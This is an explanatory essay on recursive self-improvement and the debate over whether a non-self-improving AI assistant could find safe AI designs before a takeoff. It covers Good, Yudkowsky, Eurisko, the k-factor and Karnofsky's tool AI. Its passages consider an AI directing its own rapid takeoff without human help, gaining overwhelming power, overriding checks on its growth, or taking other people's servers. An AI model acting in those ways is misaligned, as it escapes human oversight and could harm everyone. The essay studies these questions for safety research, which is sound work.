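# Recursive self-improvement, and whether an AI that does not improve itself could find safe AI designs faster than human researchers

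## What counts as self-improvement, and what is being asked

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI's gains in ability make it better at producing further gains, in itself or in its successor. In the 1960s, the early computer scientist I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every person at intellectual work could design a better machine than people could. That machine could then design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", and people now use that phrase for any rapid, accelerating growth in ability that recursive self-improvement might cause.

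The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) based a safety argument on that possibility in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He expected the first very powerful AI to be a "seed AI", his term for an initial AI built to improve itself until it reaches superintelligence, or ability far beyond any human's. He also expected a hard takeoff, an intelligence explosion that takes hours to weeks, too fast for people to correct mistakes. He therefore argued that the first such AI should be a Friendly AI, one that reliably benefits people and does not harm them, and that its makers would need to know how to build it that way before they switched it on.

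In theory, people could do the work in a different order. They could first build an assistant, an AI that helps with research but does not improve itself, and then use it to look for a safe design. Whether they would find one faster than human researchers working without it depends a good deal on what "improve itself" and "faster" mean, and some of the people who disagree about the answer have used these terms differently.

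### Learning, self-modification, successors and recursion

People commonly use "self-improvement" to mean four different things. The first is learning, in which a system gets better at a task through data or practice while its method of learning stays the same, as when a spam filter adjusts to one person's mail. The second is changing one's own code, which need not improve anything. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of computer viruses that keep altering their code to evade detection software, though what they do stays the same. The third is designing a successor, which produces a new system and leaves the designer unchanged. The designer may be a person, an AI or a team of both. The fourth is recursive improvement, a series of changes in which each gain makes the next one easier.

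Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorts software into three levels on this basis. The lowest is plain self-modification, which includes the virus. The second is self-improvement, which includes genetic algorithms, programs that generate many candidate solutions, keep the best by some well-understood measure, and vary those. Such programs find the easy gains early and then slow down, and their underlying method rarely turns into a fundamentally better one. The top level is recursive self-improvement, in which the system gets "better at getting better" by replacing its original method with a different one, several times. Buying more memory for a program does not qualify, because the program is no better at improving itself afterwards, but inventing a faster kind of memory would. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software at the top level, and *Self-Reference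 in Large Language Models* (2026), which restates the scheme, still finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached it.

One of Yampolskiy's examples shows why recursion needs its own name. Suppose a program that makes other programs run faster is applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it finds nothing left to change. The program has improved itself repeatedly, but the total gain is small.

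Improvements can also build on each other without any program changing its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement spread across AI agents, people, automated tests and computing hardware. The process is recursive because the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that this is happening.

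### Five steps from a fixed program to one that rewrites itself

This scale sorts systems by how they change and by how much people are involved in the change.

1. A fixed program. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by searching through huge numbers of positions. Playing a game did nothing to its code.
2. A model that people train with an algorithm they chose, and then freeze. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine what it does. In a frozen model the weights no longer change while people use it. A chatbot that answers a million questions on Monday and has exactly the same weights on Tuesday is a frozen model.
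3. A model whose output people use to build its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its codebase in May. People still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust.
4. A model that designs and trains its successor without people. Imagine a company that gives a model a data centre and goes home. The model picks a design, runs the training, tests the result and hands the job to the new model. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet".
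5. A program that rewrites itself as it runs. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, consisted mostly of rules of thumb in the form of short pieces of code. Some of the rules altered other rules, including the ones that did the altering. "Investigate extreme cases", for instance, became "investigate cases close to extremes". Many alterations simply crashed, and Eurisko threw those away.

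A system's step on the scale does not measure its ability. Eurisko, which Yudkowsky called the first truly self-enhancing AI, could do far less than any 2026 language model with frozen weights. A high step does not guarantee recursion either, since recursion might start at step 3 or might never start, even at step 5.

Real systems can also be at more than one step at once. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found the terms "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" used for very different ambitions. Some systems update their weights while in use. Others keep their weights frozen but edit their own harness, which is the instructions, tools, stored notes and code around the model that make it a working agent. Such an agent is at step 2 if judged by its weights, but at step 5 if judged by its harness. Freezing the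 weights is therefore not enough to make an AI an assistant in the strict sense.

Chen and his co-authors instead distinguish "bounded" refinement, where a system gets better against a fixed outside standard such as a set of tests, from open-ended self-improvement, where the system also changes the standard. Nearly all of the papers they surveyed study the bounded kind.

### Where the line falls

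Authors place the start of self-improvement at different steps, and the choice settles a lot in advance.

The broadest definitions begin at step 3. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts any process in which AI helps with its own research and development, gets better as a result, and then helps more. "Self" here means only that the process feeds back into itself. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires a system to take part in modifying itself, keep the changes, and use the revised version for later improvement. By definitions like these, recursive self-improvement is already under way at the leading AI companies.

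Observers of the same companies disagree about whether there is a loop. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. It says that AI-assisted AI research looks to some observers like the early stage of Good's feedback process, and to others like the change from paper to spreadsheets. Yampolskiy takes a position between these two. He classes joint human and AI work on better AI as "indirect" recursive self-improvement, but partly withdraws that label because the scientists in the team do not themselves improve.

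Anthropic reserves the term for step 4, an AI that can develop its own successor fully autonomously. A group of scientists drew a similar line at the 2024 International Dialogues on AI Safety, calling for a rule that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out, however, that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. If an engineer approves a thousand changes a day without reading them, the project is only nominally at step 3.

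The *Seed AI* entry on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers publish, has the narrowest definition: an AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention (step 5). Taken literally, this excludes a model that trains a separate successor, which seems too narrow, since the successor could be just as dangerous.

Yudkowsky draws the line at human understanding rather than at any of the steps. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* (KANSI), an entry on a now-defunct reference site, describes a powerful AI that people build from algorithms they understand and that does not extensively modify itself. In the discussion below the entry, Yudkowsky grants that one could describe a neural network in training as "improving itself", but he does not count it because people still understand the algorithm. His line therefore divides step 3, since code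 that a model wrote is acceptable only if people can follow it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied on the same page that he saw no meaningful distinction between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design.

Two older terms, "tool AI" and "planning Oracle", sound like names for an assistant but describe something slightly different. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI", an AI that works out options and shows them to people without acting on them, much as Google Maps shows a route but leaves the driving to the user. In his 2012 *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky calls much the same thing a "planning Oracle", an AI that answers questions by producing plans, and adds "non-self-modifying" as a separate condition. He was right to keep them separate, because an AI that doesn't modify itself can still act in the world, by sending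 emails or running experiments, and one that only displays plans could rewrite its own code between questions.

A frozen model at step 2 that people use for safety research is clearly an assistant. Much of the evidence on how AI helps with research is awkward to use because it comes from companies at step 3. Their assistant this year is better than last year's partly because last year's helped build it.

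### Friendly AI, alignment and design ideas

"Friendly" with a capital F is a technical term. According to the Alignment Forum's entry, a Friendly AI need not be personable, fun to be around, or even sentient. In 2001, Yudkowsky defined the field of Friendly AI as the study of how to get helpful and harmless actions from AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. He divided the problem into three parts: an AI has to make the right decisions (content), be able to learn what the right decisions are (acquisition), and want to learn them (structure). He thought the last part was unique to Friendly AI. All of this had to survive drastic changes in the AI's intelligence and design.

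Most researchers now call the problem alignment. The newer term is broader and includes the misbehaviour of today's models, which nobody expects to become superintelligent by themselves overnight. It also includes goals well short of a superintelligence that one could trust with everything. Many alignment researchers would be content with an AI that does limited jobs and stays under human control. Automated alignment research is alignment research in which AI systems do much or all of the work.

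The assistant would look for design ideas, which can be proposals, experimental results or proofs. Yudkowsky proposed in 2001 that an AI should treat its goals as guesses about what "Friendliness" really is, and its programmers' statements as evidence, so that it would have a reason to accept correction. In April 2026 Anthropic published experimental results from AI agents that investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Yampolskiy would like a proof that a program keeps its original goals after rewriting itself, but notes that any such proof covers one version of the code, so each rewrite needs a new one. An AI might be very quick at producing one kind of design idea and little use at another. A computer can check a formal proof and a second team can repeat an experiment, but somebody has to judge whether a proposal is any good.

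### Three meanings of "faster"

The easiest standard to meet is that people find a safe design sooner with the AI assistant than they would without it. One could test this by removing the assistant and measuring how much the research slows down. This is easily confused with a different test, which removes the people instead.

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, distinguishes speeding people up from working without them in a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In farming, she notes, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but by 100% without people, because the machines would sit idle. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point when machines can first make some progress in a field alone, "parity" for when losing them would hurt more than losing all the people, and "supremacy" for when work would go better with the people gone. She thought AI research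 was close to adequacy but probably not there, because agents left to themselves would get stuck within weeks. An AI assistant could be well short of adequacy and still speed people up enormously.

A harder standard requires the work to finish before someone builds a dangerous system, so everyone else's speed matters too. Suppose that, at the human pace, a safe design is thirty years away and a dangerous system is ten. If assistants double the speed of both kinds of research, the safe design arrives in fifteen years and the dangerous system in five, so the safe design still comes too late. For both to arrive at the same time, assistants would have to triple the speed of safety research without speeding up the other work. Cotra told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the frontier AI companies' safety plan is essentially of this kind, in that they would move a large part of the AI labour from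 making AI more capable to protective work once AI starts to automate AI research.

Another question is whether an assistant could find the design as fast as an AI that is free to improve itself. Nobody has built such an AI, so any answer relies heavily on theory. The question matters most if a less careful competitor is willing to allow self-improvement.

The answers to these questions can differ. An assistant that needs five years for what a self-improving AI would do in a month fails the last test, but it may still be fast enough if everyone else is more than ten years from building a dangerous system. If self-improvement peters out, as it did for the program that sped up its own code, an assistant might keep pace with a self-improving AI, but both might be too late.

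## The early Friendly AI argument from an intelligence explosion

Good wanted people to build a superhuman machine soon. He wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often drop this condition when they quote him, but the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

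On that picture, people build the machine first and then ask it how they can make it safe. In his 2001 book, Yudkowsky put the safety work first, because he thought people might get no chance to do it once an AI had passed human level.

### The argument, premise by premise

Yudkowsky spread the argument over several chapters of *Creating Friendly AI*. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. An AI that is good enough at designing minds can improve its own design. (This is Good's point.)
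2. The gains feed on each other. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one, by enough that its ability grows faster and faster instead of levelling off.
3. The growth takes weeks or hours, and the AI directs it without help from people.
4. The first AI to get there gains overwhelming power. Yudkowsky expected it to develop advanced nanotechnology quickly, which would give it "nearly absolute physical power over our world".
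5. Intelligence does not make an AI benevolent. Unless its makers have built it to be Friendly it probably won't be, and they cannot repair the mistake afterwards.
6. Takeoff does not wait for the safety work. An AI can become able to take off while its makers are still working out how to make it Friendly.

Therefore, the makers need a workable theory of Friendly AI before any AI reaches the point where takeoff is possible.

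Premise 1 is hard to dispute, at least for an AI that programs as well as its makers. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that most people who rejected the scenario objected to its speed.

### "Conservative" assumptions

The speed appears in a table in which Yudkowsky contrasts two meanings of "conservative". A conservative accountant forecasting a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected number of drivers, while a conservative engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted AI safety to be conservative in the engineer's sense.

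| Conservative for a forecaster | Conservative for a Friendly AI designer |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement is slow and needs people's help or real-world trials | The AI makes rapid changes to itself, with no human input or real-world experience along the way |
| Takeoff requires nearly human intelligence | A self-modifying program without general intelligence can start the process |
| Takeoff lasts months or years | Takeoff lasts weeks or hours |
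| Friendliness has to survive small changes in the AI's intelligence and outlook | Friendliness has to survive drastic ones |
| The AI lives within the world economy and must cooperate to succeed | The AI has its own nanotechnology and need not bargain with anyone |
| If the first version goes wrong, someone can pull the plug | The first version must contain no error from which people cannot recover |

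A scenario does not have to be likely to justify a safety margin. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a rough calculation. If you simply multiply stakes by probabilities, a 0.1% chance of an AI with power over billions of lives matters as much as the certainty of an AI that controls the traffic for a few million people. But he did not assume an extremely fast takeoff only as a safety margin. He wrote that he thought it was the most likely outcome.

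It matters which of these he was relying on. Extra steel in a bridge costs money but does little other harm. Planning as if no useful AI will exist before takeoff could do much more harm, because anyone who plans that way won't try to build one. So the right-hand column seems a sensible standard for testing a finished design, but it has to be true if someone uses it to decide how to spend the years before takeoff.

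### Why takeoff would not wait for safety work

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that two things determine when a hard takeoff becomes possible: how much computing power an AI has, and how good it is at rewriting its own source code. The amount of safety work in the system makes no difference. A team could be halfway through that work when its AI crosses the line. (He considered having the AI hold back while the programmers caught up, a "controlled ascent", but said he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during one.)

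He thinks cheaper computing makes this worse. Only a brilliant researcher can build an AI on slow computers, but any good programmer can do it on fast enough ones, and someone might do it by accident on a global network a million times as powerful as a human brain. An AI built later also has more hardware available, so its takeoff can start from a lower level of intelligence and go faster.

But inventing a theory of Friendliness takes the same intelligence however good computers get. He concluded that waiting would not make the safety problem easier, and that it would be best to build a Friendly AI shortly after AI first became feasible. He did not expect Friendliness to take long to program. He thought even a rushed project would spend at least ten times fewer programmer-hours on it than on the rest of the AI, although the theory might require deeper understanding.

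This comparison would not hold if an AI could do part of the theoretical work, because more computing power would then speed up the theory as well, and the difficulty for people would no longer stay constant. Yudkowsky came close to saying so in the same book, when he suggested that a Friendly AI working as a researcher would tend to speed up defensive technologies ahead of offensive ones. But his researcher is already Friendly, so it could not help people work out how to build the first Friendly AI. He did not discuss an AI that is useful for the theory without being trustworthy enough to run the world.

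### The 2008 argument: feeding the bottom level into the top

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the intelligence explosion in a long series of blog posts. Robin Hanson, an economist, doubted that a single AI could pull away from the rest of the world. Yudkowsky used the debate to give a more careful argument for premise 2, which divides the work behind any solved problem into levels. For a bridge, they are:

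- the object level, where engineers design this particular bridge;
- knowledge, such as what they know about gravity;
- metaknowledge, or knowing how to get knowledge, such as the scientific method;
- the cognitive level, which is the brain circuitry that they think with;
- the metacognitive level, which is whatever process designed that circuitry. For people, this is natural selection.

Over human history, the lower levels have changed enormously, while brain circuitry has hardly changed. Farming fed more inventors, and some of their descendants invented science, which made people better at inventing, but nobody could use these advances to redesign a brain.

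With an AI, however, the lowest level can do the work of the highest, because an ordinary object-level job can improve the AI's own mind. Suppose someone asks it for a better method of storing and retrieving memories, which is an object-level job just as writing a chess program is. The AI's own memory uses the old method, so it can install the new one in itself and start the next job with a better mind.

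Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to reinvesting interest. If a bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends each payment, the bond has paid out $30 after three years. The total, *y*, grows linearly, *y = mt*, where *t* is time and *m* is the yearly payment. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, the growth rate is proportional to the amount already held, *dy/dt = my* (where *m* is now the interest rate), so the total grows exponentially. An AI that redesigns itself would have several processes feeding one another in this way, and the output of the last would determine how fast the first runs.

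Yudkowsky expected such a chain to "flatline or blow up". If each improvement leads, on average, to less than one further improvement, the gains shrink and the process stops, as it did for the program that sped up its own code. If each leads to more than one, improvements come faster and faster. Gradual growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole". The mathematician John von Neumann had described a similar threshold decades earlier. He thought that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines more complex than themselves.

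The bond is an awkward example for Yudkowsky because money at compound interest neither flatlines nor blows up, and it can grow at any rate. One reader pointed out that *m* can be any number, so nothing in the equation separates slow growth from fast. Yudkowsky himself had said that equations like these cannot really describe a self-improving AI. Another reader, Phil Goetz, then asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a gradual takeoff if he could not calculate the path. Yudkowsky replied that these are different problems, just as one can estimate how small a gap an asteroid would have to pass through to hit the Earth without knowing exactly where it will go. In his view, most possible speeds are far too slow or far too fast for people, much as most of the universe is far too cold or far too hot for them.

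This is not a good reply, because the speed of takeoff is connected to human speeds. As Goetz pointed out, people would improve the AI, perhaps for many years, before it took over that work, and it would still depend on the human economy for parts for some time afterward. The process therefore starts at a human pace, and the question is how quickly it accelerates beyond that.

### The objection from diminishing returns

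Goetz also attacked premise 2 directly. He argued that knowledge builds on itself only while it spreads into new fields. People who stay with one problem, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, get "logarithmic returns", meaning they must multiply their effort each time to make the same amount of progress. If the first advance took ten researchers, the next might take a hundred and the one after that a thousand. An AI that keeps working on how to improve itself is staying with one problem, so its progress should slow down too.

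Yudkowsky thought that the history of the human brain nearly rules out the idea that better brains become exponentially harder to find. If they did, evolution should have slowed down as it approached the human level. But going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human intelligence also did not need a vastly larger brain, since ours is only about three times as big as expected for a primate of our size.

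He then challenged Goetz to name something other than diminishing returns that would hold an AI back. He said human economies have mechanisms that slow growth, such as bureaucracies that add paperwork whenever times are good, but these exist because people are foolish and want conflicting things, and an AI would not have them. If it did come across one, he asked, "why wouldn't the AI just stomp on the mechanism?" Another participant, Michael Vassar, disputed the example of chips, saying that spending on chip-making had grown exponentially but the number of features on a chip had doubled more quickly.

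The evidence from evolution is relevant, but it covers intelligence only up to the human level, and premise 2 is mostly about what happens above that level. Evolution is also a blind process, and Yudkowsky conceded that an intelligent designer might run into diminishing returns where evolution did not, since a designer could take all the easy gains first. He found this contrived, because the returns would have to fall off in just the right way to produce a gentle takeoff. Goetz was willing to accept that a takeoff was probable, but he wanted "equations worked out with specific numbers" before he would call it "almost inevitable". The closest anyone in the discussion came to providing these was mentioning the growth of the computer industry since the 1950s.

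### Eurisko

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, noted that researchers had tried for half a century to build a system that could learn and improve itself indefinitely, and had consistently failed. Sceptics called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy".

The most interesting attempt was Lenat's Eurisko, a program whose rules of thumb could change one another. According to *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a forum post by a programmer who wanted to rebuild it, Eurisko reportedly became world champion at a wargame and designed good integrated circuits. In *Recursion, Magic*, a post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. A reader asked why that would be true of a program that was a quarter of a century old.

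Eurisko improved itself for a while. Some of the rules it altered worked noticeably better and even made a few more changes to themselves. Then it stopped improving. Yudkowsky attributes this to Eurisko being far worse at design than the person who wrote it. In his view, it made the few improvements it could find, and these did not make it capable of finding more. He therefore counts it as a case of flatlining, and thinks it is weak evidence about what a much stronger program would do.

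That explanation is plausible, but any failure can be blamed on a weak program. It is also hard to check, because Lenat never released the source code, despite requests, and the programmer who hoped to rebuild Eurisko could not tell from Lenat's introductory paper how its main loop worked. One participant in the 2008 discussion believed that Eurisko had never stalled and that Lenat had become bored with supervising it.

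Yudkowsky had drawn a different lesson in 2001. He thought Lenat took a real but tiny risk by switching Eurisko on, because nobody knew at the time that such a program could not take off. If it had, nothing in its design would have made it Friendly. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists thought it very unlikely that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but took the possibility seriously enough to write a paper with the calculations. As far as he knew, nobody had ever regarded Eurisko as a risk.

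### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, went some way towards the numbers Goetz had asked for. He restated premise 2 as a question about return on investment: if a mind uses its thinking to improve its own algorithms or acquire more hardware, how much extra thinking does it gain?

Yudkowsky introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. The doubling was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons appear after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the doubling time would have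 been a tenth of a second. Fermi knew in advance when the reaction would become dangerous because he understood uranium. Nobody understands thinking nearly so well. Yudkowsky used *k* as a metaphor to separate three cases, and did not claim that AI would behave like a reactor.

In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is less than 1. Each further performance gain of the same size takes exponentially more effort, as Goetz had suggested. People might build an AI as clever as von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve only a little more than one copy would, and it would not be worth the expense.

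In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. No single AI matters much compared with the world economy, so AI speeds up growth gradually, perhaps until the economy doubles every year or even every month. This is roughly Hanson's view. Such growth would be very disruptive, but people would have some chance to react.

In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. The AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on other people's servers, without having to wait for a new chip factory.

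In a fizzle, an assistant would not have to find a safe design before a takeoff, but it would probably not be much use either, because safety research would face the same great difficulty. Combustion is the best case for an assistant, because AI labour becomes plentiful while there is still time to use it. The 2001 argument applies fully only in an explosion.

Yudkowsky looked for evidence about *k* in past progress and found almost every kind of growth. Deep Blue had a chess rating of around 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached about 3,200 with roughly a fifth of the computing power, so better software more than made up for weaker hardware. In science, the number of papers grew exponentially, but he suspected that in many fields this produced only a constant amount of progress each year. He thought social factors reduced the average researcher's contribution about as fast as new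 researchers joined. If he is right, how much a thousand copies of an assistant could contribute depends heavily on whether they would work like a thousand extra scientists or like one much better scientist.

Yudkowsky also did not think that one could simply extend an old trend. Faster researchers should get through the same work faster, so a trend that human researchers produced gives only a minimum speed for the new one. Even that minimum assumes that the work does not get harder at the same rate as the researchers speed up. For example, suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then start running on those computers. The next doublings take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and on paper the speed becomes infinite after 36 months, though Yudkowsky did not believe that figure.

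*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* proposes research but does not calculate *k*. Yudkowsky wanted others to write down possible growth curves, discard those that conflict with history, and see what the rest predict. He expected most of the remaining curves to predict an explosion, but thought early attempts would probably yield the answer "Dunno".

### Forecasts of the date

Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. A note of his in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* dates the final version to May 1964, so his forecast allowed a little over 35 years.

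Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, based his forecast on hardware. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that a computer would need to perform about a hundred trillion calculations per second (100 teraflops) to match the human brain. Yudkowsky pointed out that supercomputers reached this speed in 2008, several years earlier than Moravec had predicted, and that no human-level AI appeared, so hardware was evidently not the main obstacle.

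Yudkowsky declined to name a date in 2013, writing "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" He and his colleague Carl Shulman both had very wide ranges in mind, but their middle estimates were 45 years apart.

None of this refutes the argument, because none of its premises includes a date. But it affects how much an assistant could achieve, because each decade without a takeoff gives AI more time to get good enough to help with the theory.

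### What the argument implies for an assistant

If all six premises hold, people must work out before takeoff the part of the safety theory that covers how to make an AI want to find and correct its makers' mistakes. They do not have to settle every moral question. One of Yudkowsky's conservative assumptions was that the programmers would make fundamental philosophical errors, so he wanted a design that could recover from them.

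The conclusion depends on every premise. If self-improvement levels off early, there is no takeoff to prepare for. If takeoff lasts years, people can correct some mistakes as they go, with help from the AI systems of the time. Spreading power among many AIs would make a single failure less final, although Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that somebody would still have to solve the problem before the whole group took off, and that higher returns would leave less time to do it. If clever AIs were benevolent by nature, nobody would need the theory. Yudkowsky argued against natural benevolence with a thought experiment in which a machine that can work out which actions would lead to the most paperclips is connected to something that carries out those actions. The result is a highly capable agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. If people could reliably postpone takeoff, they could take as long as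 they liked to develop the theory.

Together, the six premises establish a deadline, but they do not show that people have to meet it without AI's help. That conclusion also requires assuming that no AI can contribute much to the theory before takeoff becomes possible. Yudkowsky had some grounds for thinking so. In 2001 he allowed that takeoff could start in a program without general intelligence. In 2013 he guessed that an explosion would need an AI much better than an optimising compiler, but far less capable than one that matched von Neumann and ran faster and in parallel. If the threshold is that low, an AI might take off before it could help with the theory.

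So far, AI has become useful for alignment research without an intelligence explosion happening first. AI agents ran Anthropic's alignment experiments in April 2026, for example. This does not show that letting such agents rewrite themselves would be safe, but it removes the main reason for thinking that people must do all the research alone.

A careful team still faces the deadline and cannot delay it just by holding its own AI back. Yudkowsky expected a project that made its AI prove each change correct to be at a significant disadvantage against competitors that did not require this. A project that relies on an assistant gives up self-improvement altogether, so it would have to find a safe design before any of those competitors' AIs took off.

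## The case that an AI assistant could find safe designs first

Holden Karnofsky did not accept that people would have to work out the theory of Friendly AI without AI's help. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued about this in a phone call and about six weeks of emails. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to found Skype, thought highly of the Singularity Institute, the small charity where Yudkowsky worked. Karnofsky was assessing it for GiveWell, and suspected that its research would be obsolete before anyone needed it. (Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call, and doubted that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to whatever actually happened.)

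### A tool in a few lines of code

Tallinn worried that a powerful AI might do damage just by working out an answer, for example by turning the whole planet into computing hardware to check its result. Karnofsky replied with a program of two lines. One line predicts what would follow from a hypothetical action, and the other prints the prediction. A few days later he sent a longer version, which works roughly like this:

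1. The program asks what the user wants and turns the reply into a way of scoring outcomes.
2. It takes each action on a fixed list and predicts the outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. It scores each outcome and keeps the best action so far.
4. At the end of the list, it reports the best action and lets the user explore the likely consequences.

Only the prediction step has to exceed what people and computers could do in 2011. No part of the program acts, gathers more data or changes the code.

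Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) describes a tool and an agent as programs that both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. If the calculation is a separate part of the program, a programmer can turn an agent into a tool by replacing the last step. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software already allowed this, and that a tool would have no reason to trick its user because it would not be trying to bring anything about.

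Tallinn complained that the prediction function was "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. The complaint is fair, because a function that can predict the result of any action must model people, other machines and the effect of its own reports, and the simple loop around it does not show how to do this safely.

Karnofsky expected people to write this function themselves once they understood how the human brain makes predictions, but powerful AI did not come about that way. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed" and says people cannot fully describe its overall workings. Karnofsky had counted on users being able to inspect a tool's reasoning, which they mostly can't do with systems like these.

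### Would earlier theory become "moot"?

Karnofsky expected that teams of people and computers would surpass unaided people in any field before a computer could do so alone, and he saw no reason for research on intelligence and safety to be an exception. His example was a "philosopher AI" that was superhuman at philosophy and could do nothing else. He thought a team using it could quickly reproduce everything the Singularity Institute had discovered and then go much further. In 2012 he wrote that a general AI in tool form would probably make all earlier Friendliness theory "moot".

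He also thought it was very risky to rely on theory without experiments. He put the chance that switching on a Friendly design would lead to disaster above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for it. The proof might contain a mistake, or it might use the wrong definition of safety, as happens in cryptography. A tool would let people test a proposed set of goals before giving them to an agent.

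An example with invented numbers shows what "moot" would mean. Suppose the theory would take people 40 years, and after 15 years an assistant arrives that makes the work ten times as fast. If the team starts again from nothing, it needs another 4 years and finishes after 19 years in total. If it builds on the human work, it needs another 2.5 years and finishes after 17.5. The early work saves only 18 months, which is more or less Karnofsky's point. But if a competitor's dangerous system would be ready after 18 years, the early work lets the team finish six months before that system is ready instead of a year after.

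Tallinn's main objection was that Karnofsky's scenario had less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, because too many things had to go right. The first general AI had to be a tool, have no harmful side effects, and never be used to build an agent. This is a good objection to relying on one all-powerful tool, but it has less force against the route Karnofsky considered most likely, in which teams with several narrow AIs overtake the earlier research before anyone builds a general AI. Tallinn agreed that this was possible, but wanted a plausible account of how such a team would come about.

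### Useful research before useful self-improvement

The assistant would also have to be available before a self-improving AI takes off. Karnofsky argued that an AI would not be able to make useful improvements to itself until it had strong general ability. If so, any AI that could start a takeoff could already do excellent research as a tool.

His reason was that a program must be able to tell whether a change to its code is an improvement. A chess program can test changes by playing thousands of games against itself, because its programmers know all the rules. Nobody has a perfect simulation of the world in which a program could test its general intelligence. To judge the changes, its makers would need to understand general intelligence well enough to build a general AI directly.

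He added that human thinking is the product of millions of years of trial and error. A machine might think the same way on better hardware, and invent medicines and weapons, without quickly finding a better way to think. Tallinn disagreed, since evolution had to build brains from unsuitable materials and selected for survival rather than clear thinking. He expected the first general AI to find plenty of easy improvements. He also expected developers to use early versions of an AI to help program later ones, much as programmers use a compiler to compile its own next version.

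Karnofsky and Tallinn have each been partly right so far. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. As Karnofsky predicted, AI has become useful for research before it can improve itself without people. But the companies are using it to build its successors, as Tallinn predicted.

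A lot also depends on whether self-improvement comes with useful research ability or after it. If it comes several years later, an assistant has those years to work on safety, but if the two come together, it may have almost no time.

### What a fixed system avoids

The optimists also argue that an assistant is easier to make safe than a self-improving AI. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala recommended working on imperfect safety measures alongside the perfect theory. They preferred a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety (16% overall) to a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. They also thought that early general AIs might help work out how to make later ones safe, if takeoff was slow enough.

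Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the 40% was an illusion. A self-modifying AI might rewrite itself a billion times, and even a tiny chance of damaging its goals with each rewrite would add up. If that chance is *p* and the failures are independent, the AI's goals survive *n* rewrites with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over a billion rewrites, this is about 37% if *p* is one in a billion, and practically zero if *p* is one in a million. He concluded that a self-modifying AI needs exact methods that remove the separate risk at each step.

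The same calculation is a good argument for an assistant that doesn't modify itself. Here *n* is zero, so the only faults in its goals are those it had when people finished training it. Those may be serious, but they stay put while people look for them. If a team spends six months testing a frozen model, it is still testing the same model at the end. (This holds only if the model's stored notes and tools do not change its behaviour in the meantime.)

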